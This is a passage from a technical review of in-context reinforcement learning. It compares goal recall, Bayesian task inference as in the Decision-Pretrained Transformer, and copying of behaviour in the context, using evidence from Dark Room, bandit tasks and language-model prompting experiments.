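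The published curves are averages over runs (100 runs for Laskin and colleagues). They rise and then level off near the best possible return. Goal recall predicts this shape, but gradual improvement within each run could produce the same average, so the curves alone don't show which occurred.

The final return also fits this view. Zisman and colleagues used the same room, with 65 goals for training and 16 for testing. They report that a return of 6.36 is 40% of the optimum, which puts the optimum at about 15.9. The small difference from 16.5 could come from the choice of goals, or from not counting the step on which the agent arrives. One of their models reached 14.08 on the unseen goals, or about 89% of the optimum. Without the individual runs, we can't tell whether it found the goal in 89% of runs and then returned to it perfectly, or found it every time and wasted about two steps per episode.

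### Why training on experts would fail

The failure of expert distillation looks like a problem for this view. The expert-trained model also had rewards in its training data, so if a simple lookup were enough, we would expect it to have learned one.

Marks answers that predicting the expert's moves did not require the model to use rewards. The expert earns 0 on the way to the goal, and every episode ends with a reward of 1. In training, going to where the previous episode ended therefore works just as well as going to where the reward was. Because the model never sees a failed episode, it also can't learn to act differently after one.

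Under these two rules, the model would go to different places on a new task. Suppose the goal is at (7, 2). The model starts with an empty context, happens to walk to (1, 4), a goal from its training, and receives no reward. Its context now looks like the record of an expert whose goal is (1, 4), except that the rewards are missing, and the model has not learned to use rewards. So it walks to (1, 4) again. Marks guessed that expert-trained models do something like this and earn a reward only if the true goal happens to be on their path.

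Marks agreed with Laskin and colleagues that a model trained only on experts does not learn to search, but doubted that the successful model searches in any sophisticated way. When it does not know what to do, it may just imitate an agent that has not learned much yet.

Zisman and colleagues ran a useful test by adding noise to expert data. Their demonstrator was given the goal and headed straight for it, except that at each step it took a random action with probability ε. They started with ε = 1, so every move was random, and gradually lowered it to 0. The last tenth of the data contained no noise. A model trained on these artificial histories found unseen goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door, although no learning algorithm had produced the data. *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also does without data from a real reinforcement-learning algorithm.

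The result fits Marks's explanation, because noise makes some episodes fail, which makes the reward informative. But noise also adds wandering and a steady improvement from episode to episode, so the result supports the explanation of Laskin and colleagues as well. One way to separate the two explanations would be to train on competent walks to both right and wrong cells, in random order. Rewards would then vary, but the data would contain no aimless search and no improvement across episodes. The noise experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model must have copied its learning procedure from a source algorithm, because the experiment had no source algorithm.

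### Small contexts and unpredictable environments

In the comments, Marks objected more broadly that in-context reinforcement learning can only use experience still in the context, which in these experiments means the last few episodes. This is enough when one good episode shows how to play perfectly, but Marks thought it would be far too little in a large environment where actions have random effects, because the agent would keep losing the observations it needed to estimate the probabilities of those effects.

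For example, suppose that moves in a 9×9 room sometimes slip sideways, with a different probability for each cell and action. With five actions, there are 405 probabilities to estimate, and four episodes of 20 steps provide only 80 observations. Trying each action 25 times in every cell would take more than 10,000 steps, or about 500 episodes. If the probability of slipping were the same everywhere, those 80 steps would give a fair estimate, with a standard error of about 0.04 for a true probability of 0.2. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of separate probabilities the agent has to learn, rather than from randomness alone.

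A commenter asked whether Watermaze was a counterexample, since it is larger and the agent sees images instead of coordinates. Marks estimated from the published plots that the context there held only one or two episodes, and thought the same rule would work. The agent could return to where the previous episode ended if that episode ended with a reward. The commenter observed that thousands of steps pass through the context during a test, so by the end the model is working from one or two good episodes. The goal's location can stay in the context because every successful return adds a new reward, but it would drop out after enough failed episodes in a row.

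Laskin and colleagues also named long episodes as the main limitation of their method. Researchers have since studied the amount of context separately. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how much information a Transformer has to retain to do temporal-difference learning, and how accurate it can be with less. The analysis requires the network to reproduce every stage of the computation as well as the final values. Recalling a goal is far less demanding, because the network only has to retain one pair of coordinates.

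Later work also weakens the objection about random environments. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, a Transformer trained on a huge number of synthetic tasks in which the effects of actions and the rewards vary at random. It adapts using only its context, even in problems where returning to a rewarded state may not be the best policy. But it requires massive pretraining and only handles environments with discrete states and actions.

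About two years later, someone asked Marks whether larger context windows had changed this view. Marks still expected the abilities gained through in-context reinforcement learning to be a "rounding error" compared with those gained through training. Marks thought extra computation at the time of use, as in OpenAI's reasoning model o1, might matter a lot, but did not think in-context reinforcement learning was an especially efficient way to use it. This forecast about the method's importance could be wrong even if the Dark Room model only recalls the goal.

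### Whether a longer rule would be enough elsewhere

In Key-to-Door, an agent that simply returns to a rewarded cell could go to the door first and receive nothing. It can avoid this by counting the rewards it has received so far in the episode and going to where the next one came last time. With no rewards yet, the agent goes to the key, and with one reward it goes to the door. The same rule works in Dark Room, where every reward comes from the same cell.

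Most of the unseen tasks in Key-to-Door also combine a key position and a door position that the model met separately in training. With about 2,000 training tasks drawn at random, each of the 81 cells would hold the key in about 25 tasks and the door in about 25. This could help explain why models trained on only a few tasks did badly, since with 18 training tasks at least 63 cells had never held the key.

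Marks said it would be strong evidence for a general algorithm if a model trained on Dark Room learned in context to collect keys and unlock boxes. Laskin and colleagues' Key-to-Door result is different because they trained the model on Key-to-Door histories.

Simple goal recall can explain how the model turns a poor demonstration from a partly trained agent into nearly optimal play, but it does not fully explain why better demonstrations led to faster improvement. If the model only recalls the goal, the quality of the other moves should make no difference once the context contains a reward. Some of the poorest demonstrations may have contained no reward, which would delay the jump to nearly optimal play. If that does not explain the difference, the rule needs Marks's refinement that the model acts less competently when the behaviour in its context looks incompetent. This is plausible because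 the training data contain agents that have already found the goal but still wander, and a model has to recognise them to predict their actions. But the refinement also makes the rule harder to refute, because it allows both sudden and gradual improvement.

The bandit result is the hardest to explain as goal recall. There is no place to return to, and when payouts are random, one reward does not identify the best arm. If one arm pays 90% of the time and another 50%, a single payout favours the first by odds of only 9 to 5. Goal recall could be revised to "try every arm a few times, then keep choosing the one with the best average". Like UCB, this rule would be unaffected by the switch from odd to even arms. The switch therefore rules out a fixed preference for odd arms, but not a short rule like this one, which would have been a useful addition to Laskin and colleagues' comparisons.

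However, a rule that keeps averages and uses them to choose between arms is a simple learning algorithm, so for bandits the disagreement is partly about what to call the rule. Goal recall is different because it stores a location and has no estimates to improve. The bandit model was also trained separately, so its behaviour shows what this kind of training can produce but is weak evidence of what the Dark Room model does.

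### Improving on the teacher

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, cites the discussion of Marks's critique, and in the comments extends the criticism to the whole field. He argues that researchers do not carefully separate learning a skill from a teacher and learning how to learn. If you watch a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, and then win on your second attempt with the same strategy, you have learned how to beat that opponent but have not necessarily become a better learner. A distilled model may be fast for a similar reason. It may have learned from its teachers that goals stay where they are, which every new A3C agent has to discover through many small updates.

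Byrnes proposed a test in which researchers stop recording the teacher long before it reaches its best performance, then check whether the student keeps improving beyond anything in the data. The models of Zisman and colleagues come close to passing. In one experiment, the researchers never removed all the noise, so the best policy in the Dark Room data earned only 6.36, but the student reached 14.08. In Key-to-Door, the best policy in the data earned 1.0 and the student reached 1.74, even though the demonstrator rarely reached the door with the key.

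But these teachers knew where the goal was and performed badly only because of the added noise. If half of a teacher's actions are random choices among five moves, it makes the correct move 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A student that always takes the most probable move would remove the noise without discovering a new strategy. Byrnes's test requires a teacher that performs badly because it has not yet learned what to do.

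## The view that the model works out which task it is in

In the task-inference view, the model uses everything in its context, including the unrewarded steps, to narrow down which task it is in, whereas goal recall uses only the rewarded step. The main example is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) of Lee and colleagues.

### Narrowing down nine goals

Bayes' rule gives the standard for this kind of inference. Each possible task τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). After a record D, its posterior probability is

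P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

where P(D | τ) is the probability that the recorded actions would have led to the recorded states and rewards if τ were the true task. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

An agent is in a 3×3 room, with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 2, where each of the nine cells is equally likely to be the goal. It visits (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) and gets no reward. A goal in any of those cells would have produced a reward, so their probabilities drop to 0. What the agent has seen is equally consistent with a goal in any of the other five cells, so the probability of each rises from 1/9 to 1/5. If the agent then steps to (1, 1) and gets a reward, the probability of (1, 1) rises to 1 and those of the other four drop to 0.

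Here the only evidence is the visited cells and their rewards. The order of visits does not matter, and revisiting an empty cell adds no information. Once the agent has found the goal, goal recall and Bayesian inference therefore send it to the same place. *ContraBAR* (2023), which trains agents on similar problems, likewise describes the best possible behaviour as searching the possible locations, then going directly to the goal in later episodes. The two accounts can differ before the agent finds the goal, because only inference rules out the empty cells it has visited. They can also differ when one reward is not enough to identify the task.

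### Training a model to name the best action

To make a training example for DPT, the researchers draw a task, collect a record of interactions with it, and pick a query state. The label is the optimal action there, which they can compute because they know the task. In their 10×10 Dark Room, the optimal policy is to move up or down until the agent is in the goal's row, and then left or right. They collected 1,000 records of 100 random steps for each goal, and trained on 80 of the 100 goals.

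Training minimises the expected value of

−Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ)

where s is the query state, a* is the optimal action, Dⱼ contains the first j steps of the record, and M_θ is the probability that the model gives to that action. The sum makes the model predict the same label from almost no evidence and from the whole record.

When the evidence fits several tasks, the model minimizes its expected loss by spreading probability over their labels. Suppose five goals remain in the 3×3 room, as above, and the query state is (0, 1). The right action is "stay" if the goal is (0, 1), "right" if it is (1, 1), and "up" if it is any of the three cells in the top row, so the best probabilities for these actions are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. To produce these probabilities, the model's output has to depend on which goals the record has ruled out.

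Laskin and colleagues attributed their model's improvement to the improvement in its training data. DPT also does better with more experience, but its Dark Room training data are random records in which no agent gets better over time. A model can therefore learn to improve in context without seeing examples of improvement.

After training, DPT can work offline or online. Offline, it receives a fixed record that something else collected, and at each step it takes the most probable action. Online, it starts with an empty record and samples each action from its predicted probabilities. It adds its experience to the record only when an episode ends, so a reward cannot change its behaviour until the next episode.

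Sampling matters when the model has little information about the goal. Suppose every cell of the 10×10 room is equally likely to be the goal and the agent starts at (0, 0). Ninety per cent of the possible goals are in higher rows, so the most probable action is "up". In row 4, half the possible goals are above the agent and 40% are below, so it goes up again. In row 5 the proportions are reversed and it goes down. An agent that always took the most probable action would go back and forth between these two rows forever.

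### What DPT could do

In the main bandit experiment, each of five arms had an average payout between 0 and 1, with random noise added to every pull. The record could hold 500 pulls. Offline, DPT chose better arms than a rule that picks the highest average so far, which can favor a poor arm after one lucky pull. Online, its regret (the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm) was about the same as UCB's, although its training had not explicitly included exploration. It also coped with noise levels absent from training, and with arms that paid only 0 or 1.

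Lee and colleagues then tested DPT on ten arms with related payouts. Each arm had two fixed features, and its average payout was a weighted sum of them, with weights that changed from task to task. Pulling one arm therefore gave information about the others. The algorithm that produced the training records did not use this connection, but DPT did, and it performed nearly as well as LinUCB, a version of UCB that received the features in advance. Task inference predicts this result, because a model trained on many tasks learns which payouts go together. Copying the behaviour in the records would not produce it, nor would keeping a separate average for each arm.

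In Dark Room, random records from the 20 held-out goals contained an average total reward of 1.1. Given these records, DPT earned a return of 61.5 per episode. The highest possible return for a goal d steps from the start is 101 − d, which averages about 92 over the whole room, so DPT earned roughly two-thirds of the optimum. With expert records, it came close to the optimum.

A modest extension of goal recall would be enough to explain this result. DPT walked directly to the goal whenever the record contained a step onto it, and random records sometimes miss the goal. If the 100 recorded steps fell on cells independently, about 63% of records would include the goal, and a model that succeeded only in those cases would average about 58. This estimate is rough, because a continuous random walk revisits cells more often and would find the goal less often.

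DPT also made better use of random records than Algorithm Distillation, and found goals faster online. Lee and colleagues attribute the first difference to the training targets, because Algorithm Distillation is trained to improve on the behaviour in its context, while DPT is trained to predict the best action. DPT kept its advantage when both methods trained on data from the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The comparison may understate what Algorithm Distillation can do, because both models had a context of only 100 steps, or one episode, and Laskin and colleagues had needed two to four episodes for near-optimal results.

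A variant of Dark Room separates task inference from goal recall more clearly. The goal stayed in one corner, but the five actions changed places from task to task, so that "left" might move the agent up. On 20 held-out arrangements, DPT reached the optimal return of 83 every time after reading 100 recorded steps. The model has to find out what its actions do, so remembering where the reward was is not enough. It might still use a lookup of past movements rather than rewards, by finding a recorded step that went in the desired direction and repeating its action.

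### Posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues explain DPT's behaviour through posterior sampling. In each episode, an agent using this method samples one task from its posterior over tasks, follows the optimal policy for that task until the episode ends, and updates the posterior with what it saw. In bandits, the method is called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who described it in 1933. Computing the posterior is often too hard in practice, so a network that learned to do the equivalent in one pass would be useful. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) still explains DPT's success through posterior sampling.

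With five possible goals left in the 3×3 room, posterior sampling picks one at random and walks to it as though certain the goal is there. If there is no reward, the agent has ruled out that cell and any new cells on the way. This explores the room, but not very efficiently. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) compared posterior sampling with the best possible search in a small grid with a hidden goal. From the second episode on, the best search performed as well as an agent that knew the goal. Posterior sampling took six episodes to reach that level, partly because it kept crossing cells it had already checked.

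The connection with DPT is easiest to see for a single choice. If training has minimised the loss perfectly, the model's output is

M_θ(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) · π*_τ(a | s)

where π*_τ is the optimal policy for task τ. The right-hand side is also the probability of drawing a task from the posterior and then taking action a because it is optimal for that task. Sampling from the model's output and posterior sampling therefore choose each action equally often. In a bandit, where every episode consists of one choice, this is the core of the proof.

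Longer episodes need an extra condition. Suppose the agent in the 3×3 room is back at (0, 0), with the same five goals left. Posterior sampling might draw (2, 2) and go up, up, right, right. DPT instead draws a new action at every step. If it goes up twice to (0, 2), two of the five goals are still below it, so it has a 2/5 chance of turning around. Posterior sampling would never turn around there, because it would not have gone up from (0, 1) if the goal it drew were in that row.

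The theorem therefore applies to a modified DPT that also reads the states and actions of the current episode. The second move up is then consistent only with the three goals in the top row, so the model goes right with probability 2/3 or stays with probability 1/3. By the theorem, any given sequence of states and actions is as likely under this modified model as under posterior sampling. The Dark Room experiments used the original DPT, which Lee and colleagues call a convenient approximation.

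Two further assumptions are that the model matches the ideal predictions exactly for every possible record, and that whatever collected the training records chose its actions only from what it had already observed. The researchers call the second assumption compliance. An expert who knows the goal violates it. The expert's five steps directly toward (7, 2) are evidence about the goal even if no reward has arrived yet, whereas a random walker's steps are not. When the researchers trained a bandit model on records that favoured the best arm, it did behave differently, preferring arms that had been chosen often in the record.

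The theorem also does not explain success on the 20 held-out goals, because its prior consists of the training tasks and gives those goals probability 0. A reward at one of them is impossible under every task in the prior, so the posterior is undefined. The accompanying regret bound is uninformative here too, because it grows with the largest ratio of a task's probability in testing to its probability in training, and that ratio is infinite. DPT still reached these goals, so it must have learned something that carries over to new cells. Comparing its own coordinates with those of the rewarded cell would be enough.

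The equation describes only the network's output probabilities, and many different computations could produce them, including a lookup of the rewarded cell. Fang and Rajan trained their model in the same way, and their analysis of its internal activity gives more direct evidence of how it chooses a route.

### Supervised training in general

*Transformers as Decision Makers* applies its result about averaged expert actions to both DPT and Algorithm Distillation. The expert in DPT knows the task, so averaging its actions over the tasks still consistent with the record gives Thompson sampling, whereas in Algorithm Distillation the averaging gives the source algorithm. On this account, one training method can lead to two of the rival explanations, depending on which actions are used as labels.

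They also bound how far a trained model can fall short. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the model's expected total reward over T steps differs from that of the algorithm it should learn by at most a constant times

T² √R (√(log(NT/δ)/n) + √ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of training records, N measures the size of the class of models, and ε measures how closely the best model in that class can match the target. R measures how differently the target algorithm and the collector of the records behave.

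In Algorithm Distillation, the collector and the target are the same, so R = 1. In DPT, R can be enormous. If the collector chooses among five actions at random and the target always takes one particular action, R grows by a factor of 5 with every step and reaches about 95 trillion after 20 steps. This makes the bound useless for any realistic amount of data. The difficulty is that a model trained on random records later has to read records of its own behaviour, which is much more purposeful. Adding records from Thompson sampling to the training data reduces R.

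Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, address the mismatch by adding sequences generated by the partly trained model to the training data. They also show that the logarithmic loss in DPT leads to posterior sampling, while a squared error leads to the average of the optimal actions. If the best move is equally likely to be one step left or one step right, the average is to stand still, which may never reveal the right direction. They prove that in some bandit and pricing problems, a model that averages keeps losing reward at a constant rate. Choosing randomly among separate actions avoids this problem in principle, although *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) argues that DPT still explores too little when it trains on a fixed dataset.

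Lin, Bai and Mei also prove that a Transformer can approximate Thompson sampling for linear bandits and can run UCB-VI, a method for MDPs that adds bonuses for rarely tried actions. Their construction for UCB-VI uses 2H + 8 layers when episodes have H steps, or 48 layers for the 20-step Dark Room. The models trained by Laskin and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues have four layers. The proof therefore does not show that these models have room for such an algorithm, though a smaller network might manage with a cleverer method.

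Their bandit experiment gives some support to the theory. They trained a Transformer to predict the best arm for each task, using records that came half from random choices and half from Thompson sampling. Its regret over 200 pulls closely followed that of Thompson sampling, even though UCB did better on these tasks. If the model had learned the most effective strategy, its regret should have been at least as low as UCB's. But two algorithms can have the same regret while choosing different arms, so a stronger test has to compare action probabilities.

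### Testing for posterior sampling

In October 2026, Chen, Du and colleagues carried out such a test in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* They derived two conditions that every posterior sampler of the relevant kind meets, whatever its prior, and checked whether trained models meet them.

The first condition concerns sufficient statistics, summaries that contain all the information a record holds about the task. For a bandit with a known amount of noise, the number of pulls and the total payout of each arm are sufficient. If an arm paid 0.2 and 0.8 in one record and 0.5 twice in another, both records give the same evidence about its average payout, so a posterior sampler must give the same action probabilities for both. The researchers changed records without changing these statistics, either by sorting the steps from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each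 arm's payouts with new values that had the same average.

The second condition is the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian cannot expect to change its mind in a particular direction. In the 3×3 room with five possible goal cells left, one unvisited cell has probability 1/5 of being the goal. If the agent checks that cell, its probability becomes 1 with a chance of 1/5 and 0 with a chance of 4/5, which averages 1/5. If the agent checks another of the five, the first cell's probability becomes 0 with a chance of 1/5 and 1/4 with a chance of 4/5, which also averages 1/5. Likewise, when a posterior sampler extends its record with its own predictions, its action probabilities must stay the same on average.

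DPT predicts only actions, so it cannot extend a record by itself. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the best action and its reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling.

They tested the models on bandits with normally distributed payouts, with payouts of 0 or 1, and with the linear structure described earlier. All three models failed every test of the first condition, both offline and online. DPT's p-values for these tests ranged from 0.0002 to less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true average difference were zero. On the second condition, DPT′ failed every test and GDPT failed all but two, which had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

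These p-values show that the differences are real but don't measure how large they are. Each test of the first condition compared 5,000 pairs of records, enough that an average shift of only half a percentage point in one action's probability, with a standard deviation of one point, would give a p-value of around 10⁻²⁷⁰. The models' performance suggests that the differences do limited harm. In the bandits with normally distributed payouts, GDPT's regret stayed close to that of Thompson sampling, although its action probabilities still differed measurably.

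Sensitivity to order is not the main reason for the failures. Chen and colleagues gave each position in the record a learned label, which the original DPT did not have. When they changed DPT and DPT′ so that order could have no effect, sorting no longer made a difference, but both models still failed when the payouts changed, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

The altered records are also unusual. A record that begins with all the lowest payouts is very unlikely to occur in training, and the replacement payouts had a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 around each arm's average, about twice the noise in the training data. A model could be close to Bayesian on ordinary records and fail on these. That failure would still violate the theorem's assumption of a perfect fit on every record, but it is a weaker finding than a failure on ordinary records.

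The martingale results for DPT′ are harder to interpret because it predicts rewards for the best arm. When it samples an arm and attaches such a reward, the imagined evidence can favour that arm too much. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward half the time, and another gives one either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. A perfect predictor of the best action and its reward would start by giving the uncertain arm a 0.5 probability of being best, and one imagined pull would raise this to 0.66 on average. It would fail the test even though it had learned its task correctly. GDPT does not have this problem, and the researchers tested it on its own continuations, so its failures are the best evidence against exact posterior sampling.

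*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) shows that small Transformers can come close to Bayesian inference when the task is to rule out possibilities. In one experiment, a model learned to predict a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. Each pair it reads rules out one output for the remaining inputs, much as an unrewarded visit rules out a cell. The right prediction for a new input gives equal probability to every unused output. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings and the model trained on 100,000, so it could not have memorised them. On new inputs, it misplaced only 2.7% of its probability on average. But it only had to predict from a given record, not choose what to observe.

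The results of Chen and colleagues therefore count against the claim that trained models of this kind are exact posterior samplers, and against using good performance as evidence that they are. The results are still consistent with the looser claim that a model uses its context to narrow down the task. A model can do this with somewhat inaccurate probabilities, and it is hard to explain otherwise how it uses rearranged actions and the links between arms.

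The tests covered only bandits, so they don't show what happens in Dark Room. There, a single reward leaves one possible goal, and a model with poorly calibrated probabilities can still go straight to it. Errors in those probabilities would show up mainly during the search. Researchers could look for them by giving the model one record with a single visit to an empty cell and another with ten. A Bayesian agent should treat both records the same way.

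## The view that the model copies the behaviour in its context

On this view, an episode in the context makes similar behaviour more likely, whatever reward the episode earned. Training on sequences encourages copying because agents usually keep behaving as they have so far, so a model can predict many of their actions by assuming they will.

The models of Laskin and colleagues came close to the best possible return, so they did more than replay their first successful episode. Suppose the agent wanders for twelve steps, enters the goal at (7, 2) on the thirteenth and stays there. Repeating this episode exactly would earn a return of 8 again, while walking directly to the goal would earn 16. A model that repeated its latest move out of each cell would cut out the loops but keep the detours.

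Copying without regard to reward also doesn't explain why returns would rise. If the model repeats a random episode from its context, its expected return is the average of the stored returns. With three failures worth 0 and one success worth 16, that average is 4, and adding the new episode leaves the expected average at 4. For returns to rise, something has to favour the better episodes. The reward could do this, or the model could continue a trend of improvement in the record. A language model may also have learned in training what a good attempt looks like.

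### Induction heads

Each attention layer in a Transformer usually runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. An induction head finds an earlier place in the sequence that matches the current one and retrieves what came next. After reading A, B, some other entries and then A again, it favours B. Trained networks typically do this with two layers. A head in the lower layer records with each entry the one before it, and a head in the upper layer then finds entries whose predecessor matches the current entry. The networks that Gibson and colleagues trained on many Markov chains used attention in this way.

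An n-gram is a run of n consecutive entries. An n-gram head finds earlier runs in the context that match the last n entries, then gives equal weight to every entry that followed a match and no weight to the rest. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman and colleagues built a layer of these heads into Algorithm Distillation models so that the models did not have to learn the pattern in training. In the grid rooms, they tried matching on the agent's cell alone and on the cell together with the preceding action and reward.

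Every Dark Room episode starts at (4, 4). At the start of the fourth episode, an attention head that matches the current cell to earlier visits finds the three previous starts and retrieves the move that followed each one. The model can use this to repeat an old first move, but not to tell which of the three led to the goal, because the reward may have come a dozen steps later and the representation of a step contains information only from that step and earlier ones. To choose well, the model also needs ordinary attention that looks up the reward.

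The added layer made training much easier. With 60 training goals and 1,000 learning histories in Dark Room, the researchers found an optimal model after trying just over 20 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. Without the layer, they needed more than 400. Neither kind of model generalised from only 10 goals. In Key-to-Door, the model with the layer trained on 100 tasks and earned nearly optimal returns on 100 unseen ones, while the ordinary model levelled off at a lower return.

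Zisman and colleagues calculate that their Key-to-Door data came from 7.5 million steps of experience, 27 times fewer than the 204.8 million in an experiment by Laskin and colleagues. Part of this difference may come from the source algorithm, since Zisman and colleagues used Q-learning with a table of values and Laskin and colleagues used A3C. The difference was smaller within Zisman and colleagues' own experiments, where the model with n-gram heads needed 128 training goals to perform about as well as the ordinary model did with 512.

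They also tested the heads in Miniworld, a 3D environment where the agent sees camera images. Two views of the same place rarely match in every pixel, so a separate network first converted each image into a 4×4 grid of codes, and two images counted as a match only if all 16 codes were the same. The heads helped here too, but when the matches were scrambled, the model scored 0.51, against 0.52 for a model without the layer, so the benefit came from finding the right earlier steps.

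Matching runs of one, two or three entries worked about equally well, with scores of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.76. If the heads helped mainly by replaying long stretches of old behaviour, longer matches would probably have done better. The heads seem to work more like a lookup of what happened on earlier visits to a place. Both a model that copies and one that runs a learning algorithm could use this lookup. The experiments also don't show that ordinary distilled models develop such heads during training.

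### Wrong labels in a language model's prompt

The main evidence for copying comes from language models. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of a task, such as sentences labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new case. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. When they replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models.

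Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example sentences with text from an unrelated source usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model what the inputs and possible answers look like, and that the model has already learned in training how to match them.

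However, random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses the labels in its context. Suppose a model infers which of two tasks it faces, ordinary labelling or its reverse, and gives each label a 90% chance of fitting the true task. Eight right labels and eight wrong ones cancel out, leaving the model with its prior, which favours ordinary labelling. Sixteen wrong labels would favour the reversed task by 9¹⁶ (about 2 × 10¹⁵) to 1. A model that infers its task from the labels could therefore label normally after random labels and still follow consistently reversed ones.

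Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions. Classification is the better test, because wrong options in multiple-choice questions do not form a consistent reversed task. Min and colleagues acknowledge a reply by Kim and colleagues, who found that negated labels substantially reduce classification performance.

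Larger models follow reversed labels more often. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the large models followed them so often that their accuracy on the true labels fell below chance. Small models stayed closer to the labels' usual meanings, and GPT-3's accuracy fell only to chance. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models agreed with reversed labels on only 51.6% and 52.6% of cases in two sentiment datasets, about what guessing would give.

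Every model in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), including those with little more than a billion parameters, learned reversed versions of some tasks, so size is not the only factor. The number of examples also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model needed substantially more examples to reverse sentiment labels than to take on a persona.

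Training can make a model rely more or less on the labels in its context. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 further trained to learn from examples, lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points when Min and colleagues randomised the labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training in which arbitrary symbols replace the natural labels. Models trained this way followed reversed labels much better than models trained only to follow instructions, even though they had seen no reversed labels in training. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), one task was to determine whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models that were only prompted did badly, and models fine-tuned to use examples did much better.

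The contrast probably arises because a model can often guess a natural label from the sentence alone, but can learn what an arbitrary symbol means only from the examples. Marks explains the failure of expert distillation in the same way. If a model can predict its training data well without using a signal, training does little to teach it to use that signal.

### Wrong rewards in a language model's prompt

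Language models can also improve from one attempt to the next when the prompt contains their earlier attempts and the rewards. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, observed this in classification tasks, but also found that the models reason poorly about their errors. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues, as Wang, Blaser and colleagues do, that such improvement is evidence of a reinforcement-learning algorithm running inside the network.

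Another possible explanation is that the model copies the behaviour in its context. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing the rewards. They used two sets of Python programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science in which an agent acts over many steps. The prompt contained raw attempts, each with its reward.

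In one experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B attempted 40 tasks from each benchmark repeatedly, with the record of its attempts growing each time. The researchers gave it true rewards, flipped rewards that marked the best attempts as the worst, random rewards, or no rewards. In all four conditions, the model did better than when it started afresh on every attempt. Compared with true rewards, it did slightly worse with flipped rewards on the programming problems, and about as well with random rewards or none.

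The differences between true rewards and random or missing ones were not statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On MBPP+, where scores range from 0 to 1, the average final score was 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098).

Kwon and colleagues then gave six models the same five stored attempts and varied only the rewards. They used 30 problems from each of the two programming sets, which made 360 pairs of a task and a model. They called a pair reward-sensitive if the model did better with true rewards than with random rewards, flipped rewards or no stored attempts. Only 14 pairs were reward-sensitive. Another 133 improved with true rewards but did at least as well with random or flipped ones, and 213 showed no improvement.

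The count of 14 probably makes rewards seem less important than they are. We can learn little about what causes improvement from the 213 pairs that showed none. Of the 147 that improved, true rewards came out strictly ahead in about 10%. If rewards had no effect and ties were rare, true rewards should still have come first in at least a third of these cases. The low figure therefore suggests many ties, which can occur when a model solves a problem completely in every condition, so that no effect of reward can show.

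### How often the model replays an attempt

Kwon and colleagues tested copying more directly by measuring how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced a stored program. They stored ten attempts per problem, generated 500 new programs in each condition, and compared programs by structure, ignoring superficial differences such as layout. When the prompt contained no attempts, 16.3% of the new programs happened to match a stored one, compared with 34.3% when it contained the attempts without their rewards.

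The model copied bad attempts as well as good ones. Showing the attempts raised the replay rate of the worst one from 0.7% to 3.1%, and of the best one from 1.1% to 1.8%. Adding true rewards changed these rates to 2.5% and 3.0%. Setting every reward to 0 left the overall rate at about 27%, and telling the model not to imitate repeated failures left it at about 30%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its replay rate much more, from 3.0% to 13.2%.

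Kwon and colleagues compared the effect of showing the model an attempt with the effect of rewarding it. They measured how much including an attempt in the context raised that attempt's log-probability per token. For the worst attempt, the increase was 0.416 without rewards, 0.360 with its true low reward, and 0.474 with a false high reward. Each reward changed the increase by less than 0.06, so they put the effect of reward at about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

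That percentage depends on the comparison. The gap between the false high reward and the true low one is 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. Showing the best attempt raised its replay rate by 0.7 points, and including its true reward raised it by another 1.2, so reward had the larger effect there. These results are good evidence that the model copies, including from failures. They also show that it responds to reward in the expected direction, by an amount that varies with the measure.

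### What makes a stored attempt useful

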